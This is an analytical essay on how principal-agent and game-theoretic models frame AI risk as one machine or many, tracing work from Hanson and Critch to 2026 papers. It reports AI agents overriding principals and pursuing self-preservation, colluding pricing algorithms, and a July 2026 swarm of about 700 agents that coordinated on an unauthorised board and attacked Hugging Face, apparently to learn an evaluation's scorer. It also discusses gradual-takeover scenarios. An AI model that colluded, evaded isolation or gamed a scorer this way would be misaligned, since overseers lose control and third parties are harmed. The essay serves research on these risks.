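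This omission is central to Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson's reply to Hanson in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked Christiano whether his scenario needed extremely high rents, and he said no. He expected AI to make humans richer in absolute terms unless conflict intervened, much as a rising China makes Americans richer, but he thought humans would lose their share of influence over the future. In the example, the agent gets about 16% of the combined gain of 80. The company is better off after every project, but agents that saved their rents would eventually own a good part of the economy. Principal–agent theory covers how they earn that wealth but not what they might do with it, such as fight the people who paid them.

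Carlier and Davidson also considered the older scenario in which one very capable AI does something its designers never imagined. The example can be extended to include an option that the company doesn't know about, which guarantees success and costs the agent only 5, but does the company 1,000 of damage elsewhere. With a bonus of 25, this option is worth 20 to the agent, against 12.5 for honest work, so the agent takes it. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that economists have paid little attention to such cases because the result follows so directly from the assumption. Most of their models assume a principal who knows every action the agent can take, so the modest rents in those models can't be evidence that the danger is small.

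Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists have more often studied firms that exploit the mistakes of the people they deal with. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts, an assumption that would fail for an AI that courts couldn't punish. Carlier and Davidson argued that people would promptly stop using AIs that broke their contracts. That argument seems inadequate for Christiano's second scenario, where the systems behave well until it is too late to stop them.

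Competition between agents can remove the rents if agents are able to pay in advance. An agent with savings could offer the company 12.5 for the job and still find it worth doing, and rivals would bid each other up to that price. An AI that owns nothing can't make the offer. In this model, the agents who earn rents are poor, and the rents could lift them out of poverty.

Hanson replied in the comments that he had only placed the burden of argument on those who think AI is radically different. He wrote that anyone can object to any theory that its assumptions might fail, and that real principals are surely unaware of many things already. One answer was that a sudden and massive gap in intelligence would create unawareness on a different scale. The disagreement then depends on how fast one system could pull ahead. Hanson's evidence is good for competing AIs of roughly human ability, but much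 weaker for an agent that its principal can neither understand nor replace.

A comment below Hanson's post reports a later, direct test of AI agents by Phelps and Ranson (2023), who gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task with a conflict of interest. Both models overrode their principal's objectives. This is evidence that the conflict can arise with trained models, though a toy task can't show how large the resulting losses would be.

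Others have changed who is the principal and who is the agent. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) applies both the economic theory and the common law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to AI assistants and virtual coworkers. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) make the principal an AI as well. Their supervisor program divides a task among specialised programs, each of which has information that the supervisor lacks. This does no harm while every program reports truthfully, but they cite evidence that agents built on language models can acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and deceive others to pursue them. The same theory can therefore describe one person delegating to one AI, or a group of AIs delegating among themselves with no person involved.

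### Counting both sides

A principal–agent model needs at least two parties and can include more. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classified delegation into four types, according to whether it involves one human or several, and one AI system or several. Andrew Critch also showed how bargaining weights shift towards the party that predicts better. The table gives an example of each type of delegation.

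| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human or institution** | A person with an assistant | A firm with a fleet of warehouse robots |
| **Several** | Rival states that share one treaty monitor | Competing investors, each with a trading program |

In Critch and Krueger's classification, an institution counts as one human if it is organised well enough that an AI could model it as one. They left open when this is reasonable, so the classification alone does not determine how many humans a case involves.

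Critch and Krueger thought that technical work on catastrophic risk had dealt mainly with one stakeholder delegating to one AI system, perhaps because that case is simpler and already difficult. They expected the world to move beyond it quickly, a claim they called the *multiplicity thesis*. Once somebody can delegate effectively to one powerful AI, they argued, outsiders will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, while other laboratories see what is possible and build their own. The thesis relies on the ordinary incentives of owners and competitors, and it could fail if the first system were able to stop everyone else from building one.

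Critch and Krueger did not predict whether people would cope with so many systems. One reason for hope was that countries agreed in 1987 to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But competing trading programs contributed to the "flash crash" in American stock markets on 6 May 2010. Critch and Krueger advised working on the problem before it arrives.

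They called an AI technology *prepotent* if its effect on the world would be transformative and people couldn't stop it, and they described how one could arise without any single group being solely responsible. For example, one group might deploy a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and another might publish an algorithm that supplies it. If the system found and used the algorithm, it could become prepotent even though neither group intended that. An economy could also become prepotent if self-running companies replaced human ones in mining, manufacturing and transport until they could expand without people. Humans would then have nothing to offer the companies in trade, and the companies together could be unstoppable even if each one alone was not.

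Critch and Krueger also use *operational separation* to decide whether to speak of one AI system or several. Units count as separate if each has fast connections among its own sensors, processors and actuators but slow connections to the others. By this test, a thousand programs that exchange short messages are a thousand systems, even if they all serve the same owner. Some cases will fall in between, since "fast" and "slow" are relative.

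Critch and Krueger warned against treating a group as one agent merely because its members share a goal. Suppose two delivery drones from the same firm have to meet at one of two depots but can't communicate. If each picks a depot at random, they miss each other half the time. A rule that drones always go to the northern depot would solve the problem, and so would a single message, though neither would change the drones' goal. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem offers a principled way to interpret one agent's choices. Critch and Krueger asked for a counterpart for groups with a shared goal, which would have to represent messages and norms as well as utilities and beliefs.

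### The production web

A year later Critch turned the self-running economy into a story. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, described how humanity could die out with no single person or machine as the cause. The first version goes as follows:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning, and competing companies build management software from it.
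2. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind.
3. Highly automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade increasingly with one another and with robotic factories, until this "production web" needs nothing from outside.
4. One of the firms automates engineering too, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years machines replace nearly all the workers, who leave with generous payments.
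5. Goods become very cheap. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, so regulators lose the paper trail, and antitrust law finds no harm to consumers.
6. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them quiet. By the time everyone is sure, people depend on the firms and can't shut them down.
7. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, gradually run out.

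Critch then retold it with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and countries with strict rules loosen them or decline. In a much faster version, software organisations trading in a new currency reach that ending through factories that build more factories, and three of them agree to divide the Earth among themselves.

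Critch called what the versions share a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it tends to continue when one of the participants is disturbed, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out which step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people can take the lead. Stopping one person from reaching the restaurant may be harder than persuading the whole group to go elsewhere. He suspected that aligning or shutting down one AI company might similarly do little about a process that involves all of them.

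The production web is robust because its firms compete. Suppose ten firms make the same product at a cost of 10 each, and automation would cut the cost to 7. If nine owners refuse to automate, the tenth can undercut them and expand until the price approaches 7, and the others lose almost 3 on every sale or close. The result is the same whichever owner automates first. The nine could avoid this if customers would pay 3 more for a product made by people, or if a law banned the automation at all ten firms.

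Critch listed his predecessors, including the 2013 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Alexander's writing on Moloch, and a 2018 classification by Turchin and Denkenberger that described a self-sufficient machine economy as the product of market forces, with no agent behind it. He thought such processes were a problem for mechanism design, because the rules of an interaction make them more or less likely. He declined to call the processes themselves agents because he thought that would cause more confusion than it was worth.

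### Is it still rational choice?

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had advised Critch on the concept, explained in a comment that "agent-agnostic" refers to cases where roles explain the outcome better than particular agents do. On this view, someone studying a multipolar failure should ask whether monopolies and unions exist and where regulation fits in before asking what any one firm will do.

Much of this is standard economics, although it sounds like a departure from tools that begin with an agent's preferences. The example of ten firms above is a rational-choice model in which the individuals are interchangeable. In the race model, swapping the names of two teams with the same capability changes nothing. Economists can predict that competition drives the price down to cost without knowing which firms will be left. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms need not even try to maximise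 profit, because those that happen to make profits survive.

Critch also borrowed from sociology the idea of a *field*, a social space that explains what people in it want as well as what they do. Rational-choice models usually take preferences as given. The two approaches are consistent if a market role only changes which choices best satisfy existing preferences, as in the ten-firm example. But if managers come to value production for its own sake after years of competing, the model needs an account of how preferences change, which the expected utility theorem doesn't provide.

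Christiano agreed that competition would make companies automate and reinvest heavily. But he argued that an aligned company would do this and still give its shareholders the proceeds, because competition affects how firms produce things and has little bearing on what their owners do with the results. He asked why an aligned automated chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where events were heading. In his view, the companies in Critch's story had stopped serving their owners, which is the ordinary alignment problem.

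Critch answered that the boards themselves would loosen the controls. Each automated executive at first checks in regularly with its board, but the meetings slow the company down. The board therefore tells the executive to proceed without them, even when it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wants the others to stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree. If each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owners wanted and the losses compound, about 37% remains after 10,000 decisions and almost nothing after a million.

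Christiano replied that an AI is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its owner happy from day to day while drifting away from what the owner really wants. The slips also compound only if nobody corrects them, and a competent executive would presumably want to correct them.

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how expensive it is to look after people. Christiano imagined an economy that reinvests 99% of its income and an owner who reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that the owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to the share reinvested, the fall is nearer a third, a small loss over so much growth. On the same assumption, if looking after people took half of the owner's income, only about 1% of the original share would remain. Critch doubted that the early advantage of ignoring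 human values would be tiny, since gains too small to alarm regulators could add up over time. He also thought that firms devoted to production would find it easier to cooperate with each other than whole societies would. Christiano asked for a concrete case, such as why American and Chinese manufacturers would share their methods when each earns more by selling them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. This is possible, but it doesn't explain why the producers would cooperate better than their governments.

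Shulman sided with Christiano. He argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that aligned advisers would warn leaders that everyone, including them, would otherwise die. Critch personally estimated a 10% or higher chance of extinction this century through several cultures gradually giving up control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by one power. Both sides were reasoning about many self-interested agents in competition, so the choice of tools doesn't explain their disagreement. They differed on whether the failure would happen between each owner and its AI, as Christiano expected, or between the owners, as Critch expected.

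Critch had close ties to the rationalist community. According to his LessWrong profile, he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist organization that teaches reasoning skills, and was a research fellow at MIRI. He had also worked as a stock trader at Jane Street and later joined the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. In the 2021 post he complained that people who thought technically about existential risk rarely thought that way about processes without a central agent. He recommended that they learn from *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning in which several systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment.

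### Machines that cooperate, and against whom

Critch's example of the two fields meeting was *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe and colleagues, 2020). Allan Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, and his co-authors were DeepMind researchers with backgrounds in multi-agent learning. The paper divides the ability to cooperate into understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. An agent can commit alone or with others, and either unconditionally or only if the others do the same. It can make the commitment credible through its reputation, a contract, a delegate or hardware that it can't override.

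They also discussed downsides, including exclusion and collusion. If two shops' pricing programs become better at understanding each other and keeping to agreements, they may keep prices high at customers' expense. Whether cooperation is welcome therefore depends on how it affects those outside the group.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail. *Miscoordination* happens when agents with the same goal get in each other's way, as when drones end up at different depots. *Conflict* happens when agents with different goals fail to reach a deal that would suit them all. *Collusion* is cooperation that the people affected don't want.

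They added seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Three arise between agents: they have different information, they can't always make binding commitments, and competition may select for undesirable traits. Two arise in the system as a whole: effects can spread through a network, and feedback between agents can make the system unstable. Having many agents also creates new openings for attackers, and a group may develop goals or abilities that no member has. Because of this last factor, which they called *emergent agency*, a model that starts with many agents may later need to treat them as one.

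*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) studies how language-model agents manage a shared resource. Five agents running on the same model fish a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see the results and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. The lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tonnes. Otherwise, the game lasts 12 months.

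If each agent catches 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain and grow back to 100, so each ends the year with 120 tonnes. If each catches just one tonne more, the stock before fishing falls from 100 to 90, 70 and then 30, and the lake is empty in the fourth month. Each agent ends up with 39 tonnes.

Piatti and colleagues tried 15 models on this game and on similar ones about pasture and pollution. The best model sustained the resource for the full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk, and when they were prompted to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. But all five agents in a run used the same model, so the experiment still shows that copies of one program don't automatically behave as one agent when each has its own catch.

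### Rules for an economy of agents

Economists have begun to treat such systems as market participants. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, survey how AI agents might deal with people and with each other, how they might change firms and markets, and which institutions they would need. Hadfield and Koh assume a large number of agents with little direct human oversight. Hanson likewise assumed a large number of ems, but by 2025 companies were already selling software agents that could carry out tasks for their users.

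Tomašev and colleagues proposed some of the institutions in two papers in 2025. Their *Virtual Agent Economies* classifies markets of AI agents, which it calls *sandbox economies*, by whether people design them or they arise unplanned, and by how easily their effects spread to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expected that, by default, such a market would arise unplanned and its effects would spread easily, so a crash among the agents would soon hit the human economy too. They suggested auctions to divide scarce resources among agents acting for different users, and markets built around a common goal.

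*Distributional AGI Safety* starts from the possibility that general intelligence first appears as a *patchwork* of agents. For example, one agent accepts a request for a financial report, a second finds the company's filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the calculations, though none of them could do the whole job. Tomašev and colleagues wanted such agents to trade inside controlled markets, with identities that lead back to a responsible owner, reputations that reflect past conduct, and circuit breakers that halt trading when something goes wrong. Miller and Drexler had also wanted programs to trade under rules they couldn't break, but their aim was to allocate computing resources, not to contain a danger.

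These rules need safeguards against evasion. Suppose an agent can earn 50 by cheating once, and a new identity is free. It can cheat, abandon its ruined reputation and start again under another name. If every identity requires a deposit of 60, which a cheat forfeits, the agent loses 10 by cheating. The deposit works only if the market can detect the cheating.

The number of agents also matters in auctions. Suppose two agents bid for a block of computing time in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. One values the block at 10 and the other at 8, so the first wins and pays 8. If the same owner runs both agents, or if they have agreed to share the time, the second bids nothing and the first pays nothing. The auction protects the seller only when the bidders decide independently, which the market's designer can't tell from the number of accounts.

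### One attacker or seven hundred

The question became practical in July 2026. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI attributed an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to a swarm of its own agents. In a separate investigation published in August, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

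These were many systems by Critch and Krueger's test of operational separation. They ran separately, and each sent the others about 58 messages or files on average. OpenAI was one institution delegating to many AIs, and its responsibility for them doesn't depend on whether they acted as a unit.

Their goals are harder to count. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. A single agent acting through all 700 could have had that aim, but so could 700 separate agents that each wanted a better score, since they could share the information without losing anything. The 500 or so that stayed out don't settle the question, because a single planner might have left them idle and independent agents might have declined to take part.

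A better test would be whether agents gave something up for one another. Shulman's superorganisms are single decision-makers because their members will accept deletion for the group. An agent that lowered its own score to help the others would be some evidence of a superorganism, while one that cooperated only while it benefited would look more like a member of a cartel. The difference also affects how to stop the group. Closing the message board would break up a coalition that has to negotiate, but it might make little difference to 700 agents that would each have reached the same decision alone.

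## Did the tools, the community or the assumptions decide?

Earlier writers on AI danger had to decide how many agents to model, as does anyone who analyses the Hugging Face attack. The table compares eight cases by the author's background, the tool, the premise the author added to it, and the number of AI agents that matter at the end.

| Work | Training | Ties to the rationalist milieu | Tool | Added premise | AI agents at the end |
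|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and Drexler, 1988 | Computer science, engineering | Earlier than the milieu; Miller later commented on Hanson's essay | Markets and transaction costs | Knowledge is scattered, and no program can break the rules | Many programs |
| Hanson, 1994–2016 | Computer research, then social science | Extropians list, Overcoming Bias | Supply and demand, growth models | Many minds decide separately whether to copy themselves | Up to trillions of ems |
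| Omohundro, 2007–08 | Physics | Adviser to the Singularity Institute | Expected utility | Nobody can stop the machine | One |
| Omohundro, 2009 | Physics | The same | Expected utility and game theory | Weak entities can make conquest too costly | Several |
| Yudkowsky, 2013 | Self-taught | Co-founder of the Singularity Institute | Returns on investment | Returns are high, and discoveries stay with one project | One, most likely |
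| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 | Mathematics, philosophy | Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI | Game theory | The first AI makes the others irrelevant | One, built by one of several teams |
| Critch, 2021 | Mathematics | Former MIRI fellow | Competition between firms | Any firm that holds back loses to the rest | Many companies |
| Tomašev and colleagues, 2025 | Mixed group at Google DeepMind | None evident | Market design | General ability first appears in groups of specialised agents | Many |

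The choice of tool does not reliably predict the entry in the last column. Omohundro used the same rational-agent model in both of his rows but ended with one machine in the first and several in the second. Hanson and Yudkowsky both reasoned about growth and investment, but Hanson expected many AIs and Yudkowsky expected a single winner.

The premises match the last column much better, but this is partly because each premise is whatever determines the number in that model. The match shows how the models work but can't explain why Yudkowsky found high returns believable and Hanson didn't.

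### Entailment

The game between two AI projects is a counterexample to the claim that rational-choice tools entail single-agent framings of AI risk. Omohundro, one of the writers suspected of being led to such framings by the tools, gave another counterexample in a 2009 talk. The tools don't entail multi-agent framings either, because his chess robot is a consistent model with one agent.

A group of rational agents does not always act like a single agent. The two rival owners both hurry and earn 1 each, when both could have earned 3 by taking care. Any weighted average of their payoffs is higher if both take care, so no single agent that cared about those payoffs would make both hurry. A defender could cite Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that a group that bargains efficiently acts as though it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities. But the owners' outcome is not efficient.

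One could still invent a utility function that is highest when all sides rush, as Shah invented one for his twitching robot. By that standard everything is a single agent, including a traffic jam, so the label implies nothing about danger.

The defender might also predict that rational agents will eventually merge. Some might, but Myerson and Satterthwaite's result on private information, which comes from the same body of theory, gives a reason why others won't.

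### Is one decision-maker easier to model?

Convenience is the most plausible basis for the weaker claim that the tools favour a single agent. If one owner holds both AI projects and chooses again every year, her best choice is to take care on both, for a combined payoff of 6 a year. Several plans can tie for best in a problem like this, but there is only one best total payoff.

Suppose that the projects have rival owners, and that each values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff this year. The 0.9 can also stand for the chance that the game continues for another year. Each owner takes care until the other hurries, then hurries every year after that. Lasting care is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which adds up to 30. An owner who hurries gets 4 this year and 1 in every later year, worth 13 after the same discounting. Neither gains by hurrying, so lasting care is an equilibrium. Lasting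 haste is another, because an owner who expects the other to hurry every year does best to hurry too.

Lopsided arrangements can also last. Suppose both owners take care in even years, while in odd years A hurries and B still takes care. A averages 3.5 a year and B averages 1.5. B may resent this, but has no reason to break the arrangement. If B rebels in an odd year, both hurry from then on, which is worth 10 to B, against about 14.2 for staying. Rebelling in an even year is worth 13, against 15.8 for staying.

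Each owner can be sure of at least 1 a year by hurrying. By a general result called the *folk theorem*, any achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each owner more than 1 is the outcome of some equilibrium if the owners are patient enough. In this game, those outcomes range from near-constant haste to full cooperation, and include many unfair deals that favour one owner or the other. A modeller who wants a forecast has to explain why the owners would settle on a particular one.

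This lets single-agent reasoning produce clearer warnings. Omohundro could say what his chess robot would do if someone tried to unplug it, while an equally careful theorist of two long-lived AIs might have to say that they could end up at peace, in a lasting conflict, or with one exploiting the other.

However, very large numbers of agents are also convenient to model. When Hanson's uploads copy themselves freely, a modeller need not work out what any one of them expects of another, which is roughly why he chose the competitive case. Intermediate numbers, such as three or four laboratories with systems of similar strength, are harder. Armstrong and colleagues got a definite answer for five teams by letting each choose its safety level only once, which removes the threats and rewards that make repeated games so indeterminate. Convenience therefore favours one agent, very many agents or a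 short game, and which of these a writer finds natural probably depends on what they have studied.

Machine learning has mostly focused on single agents, according to Trivedi and colleagues. They treat the choice among equilibria as the main problem, and they define cooperation as the process by which a society gets into good equilibria and out of bad ones. In their opening example, set in San Francisco in 2027, three reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users, and the restaurants' systems overbook in response. Diners go hungry outside half-empty restaurants that are officially full. Each system does well by its own measure, so testing any one of them alone would miss the failure.

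The story is invented, but Trivedi and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. The study is better evidence that a group of systems can do harm when no member has a harmful goal, though it doesn't show how often researchers overlook such cases.

### What researchers pay attention to

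Counts of published papers are only indirect evidence of whether the tools, the community or the assumptions decide the framing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety. They found that 95.4% of the papers they could classify did not engage with the other field in any depth. They sorted the arguments of the remaining 163 into 15 themes. The rarest, found in only six papers, was "Individual safety does not establish collective safety", which covers collusion, correlated failures and coordination failures between AI systems.

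That number is six of the 163 papers that discuss both fields, not six of all 3,555, so it excludes safety research on collusion between AIs that doesn't mention ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model assign the themes, with no independent check. Their collection leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the argument about single and multiple AIs took place.

Roughly one in seven of the same 163 papers discusses races between developers, several times as many as discuss the collective behaviour of AI systems. Authors who bridge the two fields are apparently more inclined to imagine several developers than several AIs that affect one another. The 2013 race model likewise includes several developers but not several interacting AIs.

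Experts' rankings of AI risks focus less on a single rogue machine than the methods of safety research might suggest. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and the experts saw one another's answers between rounds. On a scale from 1 to 5, competitive dynamics between developers or states scored 3.49, tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation followed at 3.47. Misalignment was outside the top five.

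The gap is smaller than the ranking suggests. The experts estimated that, if nobody takes further precautions, the chance of a catastrophe is 16.6% from competitive dynamics and about 17% from misalignment. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion. The experts rated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, and people who volunteer for such a panel may be more worried than their colleagues. The categories also don't determine how many AIs are involved, since a race can end in one dangerous system and a single company can centralise power with a million obedient ones.

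An older survey addressed the question more directly. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance which scenario would be to blame if AI caused an existential catastrophe, and 75 replied. The options included a takeover by one superintelligent system and both parts of Christiano's account of a slower failure. The results, published in 2021, showed considerable disagreement, and most respondents were very unsure of their own estimates. The answers predate ChatGPT and are weak evidence of opinion in 2026. They are still useful as history, because many of the respondents worked at organisations close to the rationalist milieu, and that group had no agreed single-agent picture even then.

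### Why these authors chose their models

The writers themselves most often explain their framings by their beliefs about takeoff. Yudkowsky expected one winner because he expected high returns on self-improvement. Christiano expected many systems, but wrote that fast enough progress would reduce them to the systems inside one laboratory. Both stated the condition under which they would change the number of systems they expected, which is better evidence than a guess about their motives. The framing could also influence beliefs about takeoff. Someone who starts by picturing one mind editing its own code may find a fast takeoff easier to believe than someone who starts by picturing an industry.

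Economics is a second intellectual source. Miller and Drexler took the idea of scattered knowledge from Hayek, Hanson learned supply and demand at Caltech, and both influences lead to a picture of many traders. But degrees alone can't explain this, because Miller and Drexler were not economists, and economists do not all reach the same picture. Caplan used the same economics as Hanson but treated the humans who owned the ems as the decision-makers.

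Naudé, also an economist, argued in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* that current AI and textbook economics share the same ideal agent, a maximiser of expected utility. Such an agent, he wrote, operates in what the statistician Leonard Savage called a *small world*, a decision problem whose possible states and outcomes can be listed in advance. Chess is a small world in this sense, but running a company is not, because no one could list everything that might happen. Naudé therefore reached yet another conclusion, that AI systems built as expected utility maximisers would be too confined to threaten humanity. He called existential risk from AI science fiction, though he accepted that AI had ordinary safety problems.

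The same theory led Omohundro to conclude that a machine would be dangerous and Naudé to conclude that it would be harmless. Naudé added the premise that a system stays inside the world its designers had in mind. This premise looked more reasonable in 2022 than it does now, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an evaluation they were taking part in.

The state of the AI industry may also affect which view people take. Single-AI views seem to have been most common in the early days of the field and again when OpenAI was clearly years ahead of its competitors. Now that several laboratories release comparable models, more people argue for a future with many AIs or assume one. This is an observer's impression, not based on a count. The state of the industry also can't explain the many-agent work of 1988, 1994 and 2009, when no laboratory led the way to advanced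 AI. And people who expect a single winner expect a close race before the winner breaks away, so a close race shouldn't change their minds.

The eight cases can't separate these explanations. Even if each factor had only two values (game theory or not, fast takeoff or slow, economics or not, inside the milieu or outside, one leading laboratory or several), there would be 32 combinations, and eight cases can cover at most eight of them. The cases also aren't independent. Miller commented on Hanson's essay, Hanson debated Yudkowsky, Shulman contributed an exception to Omohundro's paper and co-wrote the race model, and Critch named that model as a predecessor to his work. If one conversation changed two people's minds, it would be counted twice in the table.

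A more basic problem is that every author in the table used rational-choice tools, so the table can't show what difference the tools made. That requires a comparison with people who thought about dangerous machines without them. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines were evolving into humanity's successors. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) has a mass revolt of artificial workers, and in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) humanity depends on one worldwide machine, which breaks down. All three are older than *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, so people could imagine danger from one machine or from many without that book, although Forster's machine fails its users and does not pursue a goal against them.

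*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) presents a many-agent picture that starts from outside rational choice. It begins with Actor-Network Theory, a school of sociology that gives people and objects equal weight as participants in society, and concludes that criminologists should study crimes that arise when AI agents deal with each other. However, it also draws on the AI safety literature about groups of agents, some of which is game theory, so it did not develop this picture independently of AI safety research.

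Comparisons that hold more factors fixed are more informative than a longer table. Omohundro had the same training and the same friends in 2007 and 2009, so neither can explain why one analysis ended with a single machine and the other with several. He had asked a different question each time. The community may have influenced which of his answers people remembered. *The Basic AI Drives* became a standard reference, and Trivedi and colleagues cite it as typical of a literature focused on the lone misaligned optimiser. His talk on cooperation survives as slides. If readers favoured single-agent work, that framing could have become dominant even though the authors were more varied. Citation counts could test this, and so could an experiment in which some students learn decision theory and others learn game theory before both groups describe an AI catastrophe.

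Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also consider it an open question whether disciplines shape what safety and ethics researchers study, and they suggest that anthropologists investigate it.

### Neutral about number, but about what else?

Some critics think the tools are biased in a way that has nothing to do with the number of agents. A model of a million traders and a model of one chess robot usually share the assumption that each agent has stable preferences and acts well by satisfying them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, questions two theories that rely on preferences in this way. Rational choice theory describes what people do as roughly the best way of getting what they want, so a machine can infer their preferences by watching them. Expected utility theory defines what a rational person or machine ought to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject both as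 foundations for AI. They propose that a system with a narrow job should follow standards suited to that job, and that a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. They also describe tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent within a task but don't add up to one utility function, much like Wentworth's committee.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to measure how far the economic approach has spread. They judged that 87% used utility maximisation, 82% let preferences stand in for values, and 79% never defined or described values.

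The 87% is less surprising given how Smart and colleagues found their papers. They followed citations to four well-known works, most of them about learning from human feedback. In that method, people compare pairs of answers, a program learns to score answers as they would, and training then pushes the model towards high scores. A paper that uses the method therefore involves maximisation by definition, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge. Only about a dozen of the papers did without utility maximisation, so the sample also offers little chance to compare the two groups.

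They also argue that anyone who uses the economic framework must see values as individual, static and all of one kind. Like the claim about the number of AIs, this is an entailment claim, and most of it fails in the same way. A utility function can give weight to friendship, justice and other people's happiness at once, and the expected utility theorem allows preferences to change. The evidence on practice is also weak on these points, because the two readers of each paper agreed only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as static, and 61% of the time on whether it treated them as individual or collective.

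But the axioms do rule out some preferences. A woman might like to have $100 but refuse any chance, however small, of betraying a friend to get it. The continuity axiom requires that some chance be small enough for her to take the money. If she would still refuse, no utility function describes her preferences. A theory that counts her as irrational is not neutral about values, even if most people do run tiny risks for small gains.

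This bias could lead indirectly to the single-agent framing. Researchers who think of human values as one score to maximise may come to think of safety as giving one system the right score. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the objection of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would apply equally to Hanson's ems, so having a society of many agents would not resolve it.

*How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), a history by Paul Erickson, Judy Klein, Lorraine Daston and three co-authors, describes how American researchers in the Cold War came to equate reason with formal rules, ideally ones that a person or computer could follow without judgement. It connects this with the nuclear standoff and with military support for such work. If the book is right, rational-choice theory carried this idea of reason into every field that borrowed it, including AI. But the Cold War setting does not explain why AI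 risk is framed around a single machine, since the conflict had two superpowers and its emblematic model, the prisoner's dilemma, has two players. The sabotage pact between states described by Hendrycks and colleagues is closer to that inheritance than Omohundro's chess robot is.

In "Rational Choice and Social Theory" (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argued that rational-choice theory explains behaviour best where circumstances leave people little room to act otherwise, and that in those cases it need not describe anyone's psychology. A firm in a competitive market has to keep its costs down or close, so an economist can predict its behaviour without knowing what its managers want. The theory explains much less about a shopper's choices, which depend on her tastes because she can buy almost anything and survive.

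This answers part of the objection about preferences. Critch's agent-agnostic processes, such as the production web, do not depend on any company having a stable desire to grow, because companies that fail to grow disappear. On Satz and Ferejohn's view, rational-choice tools should be most reliable when many AIs or companies compete, and least reliable for a single machine that nothing constrains. Like the shopper's, that machine's behaviour depends on its goals, which the theory doesn't supply.

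Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove its own irrationalities even without pressure from rivals. Training also constrains a model. A laboratory discards versions that score badly, much as a market removes firms that lose money, and it can do so even when there is only one laboratory and one model. But what the surviving version will do after training, when nobody is scoring it, again depends on the model's goals.
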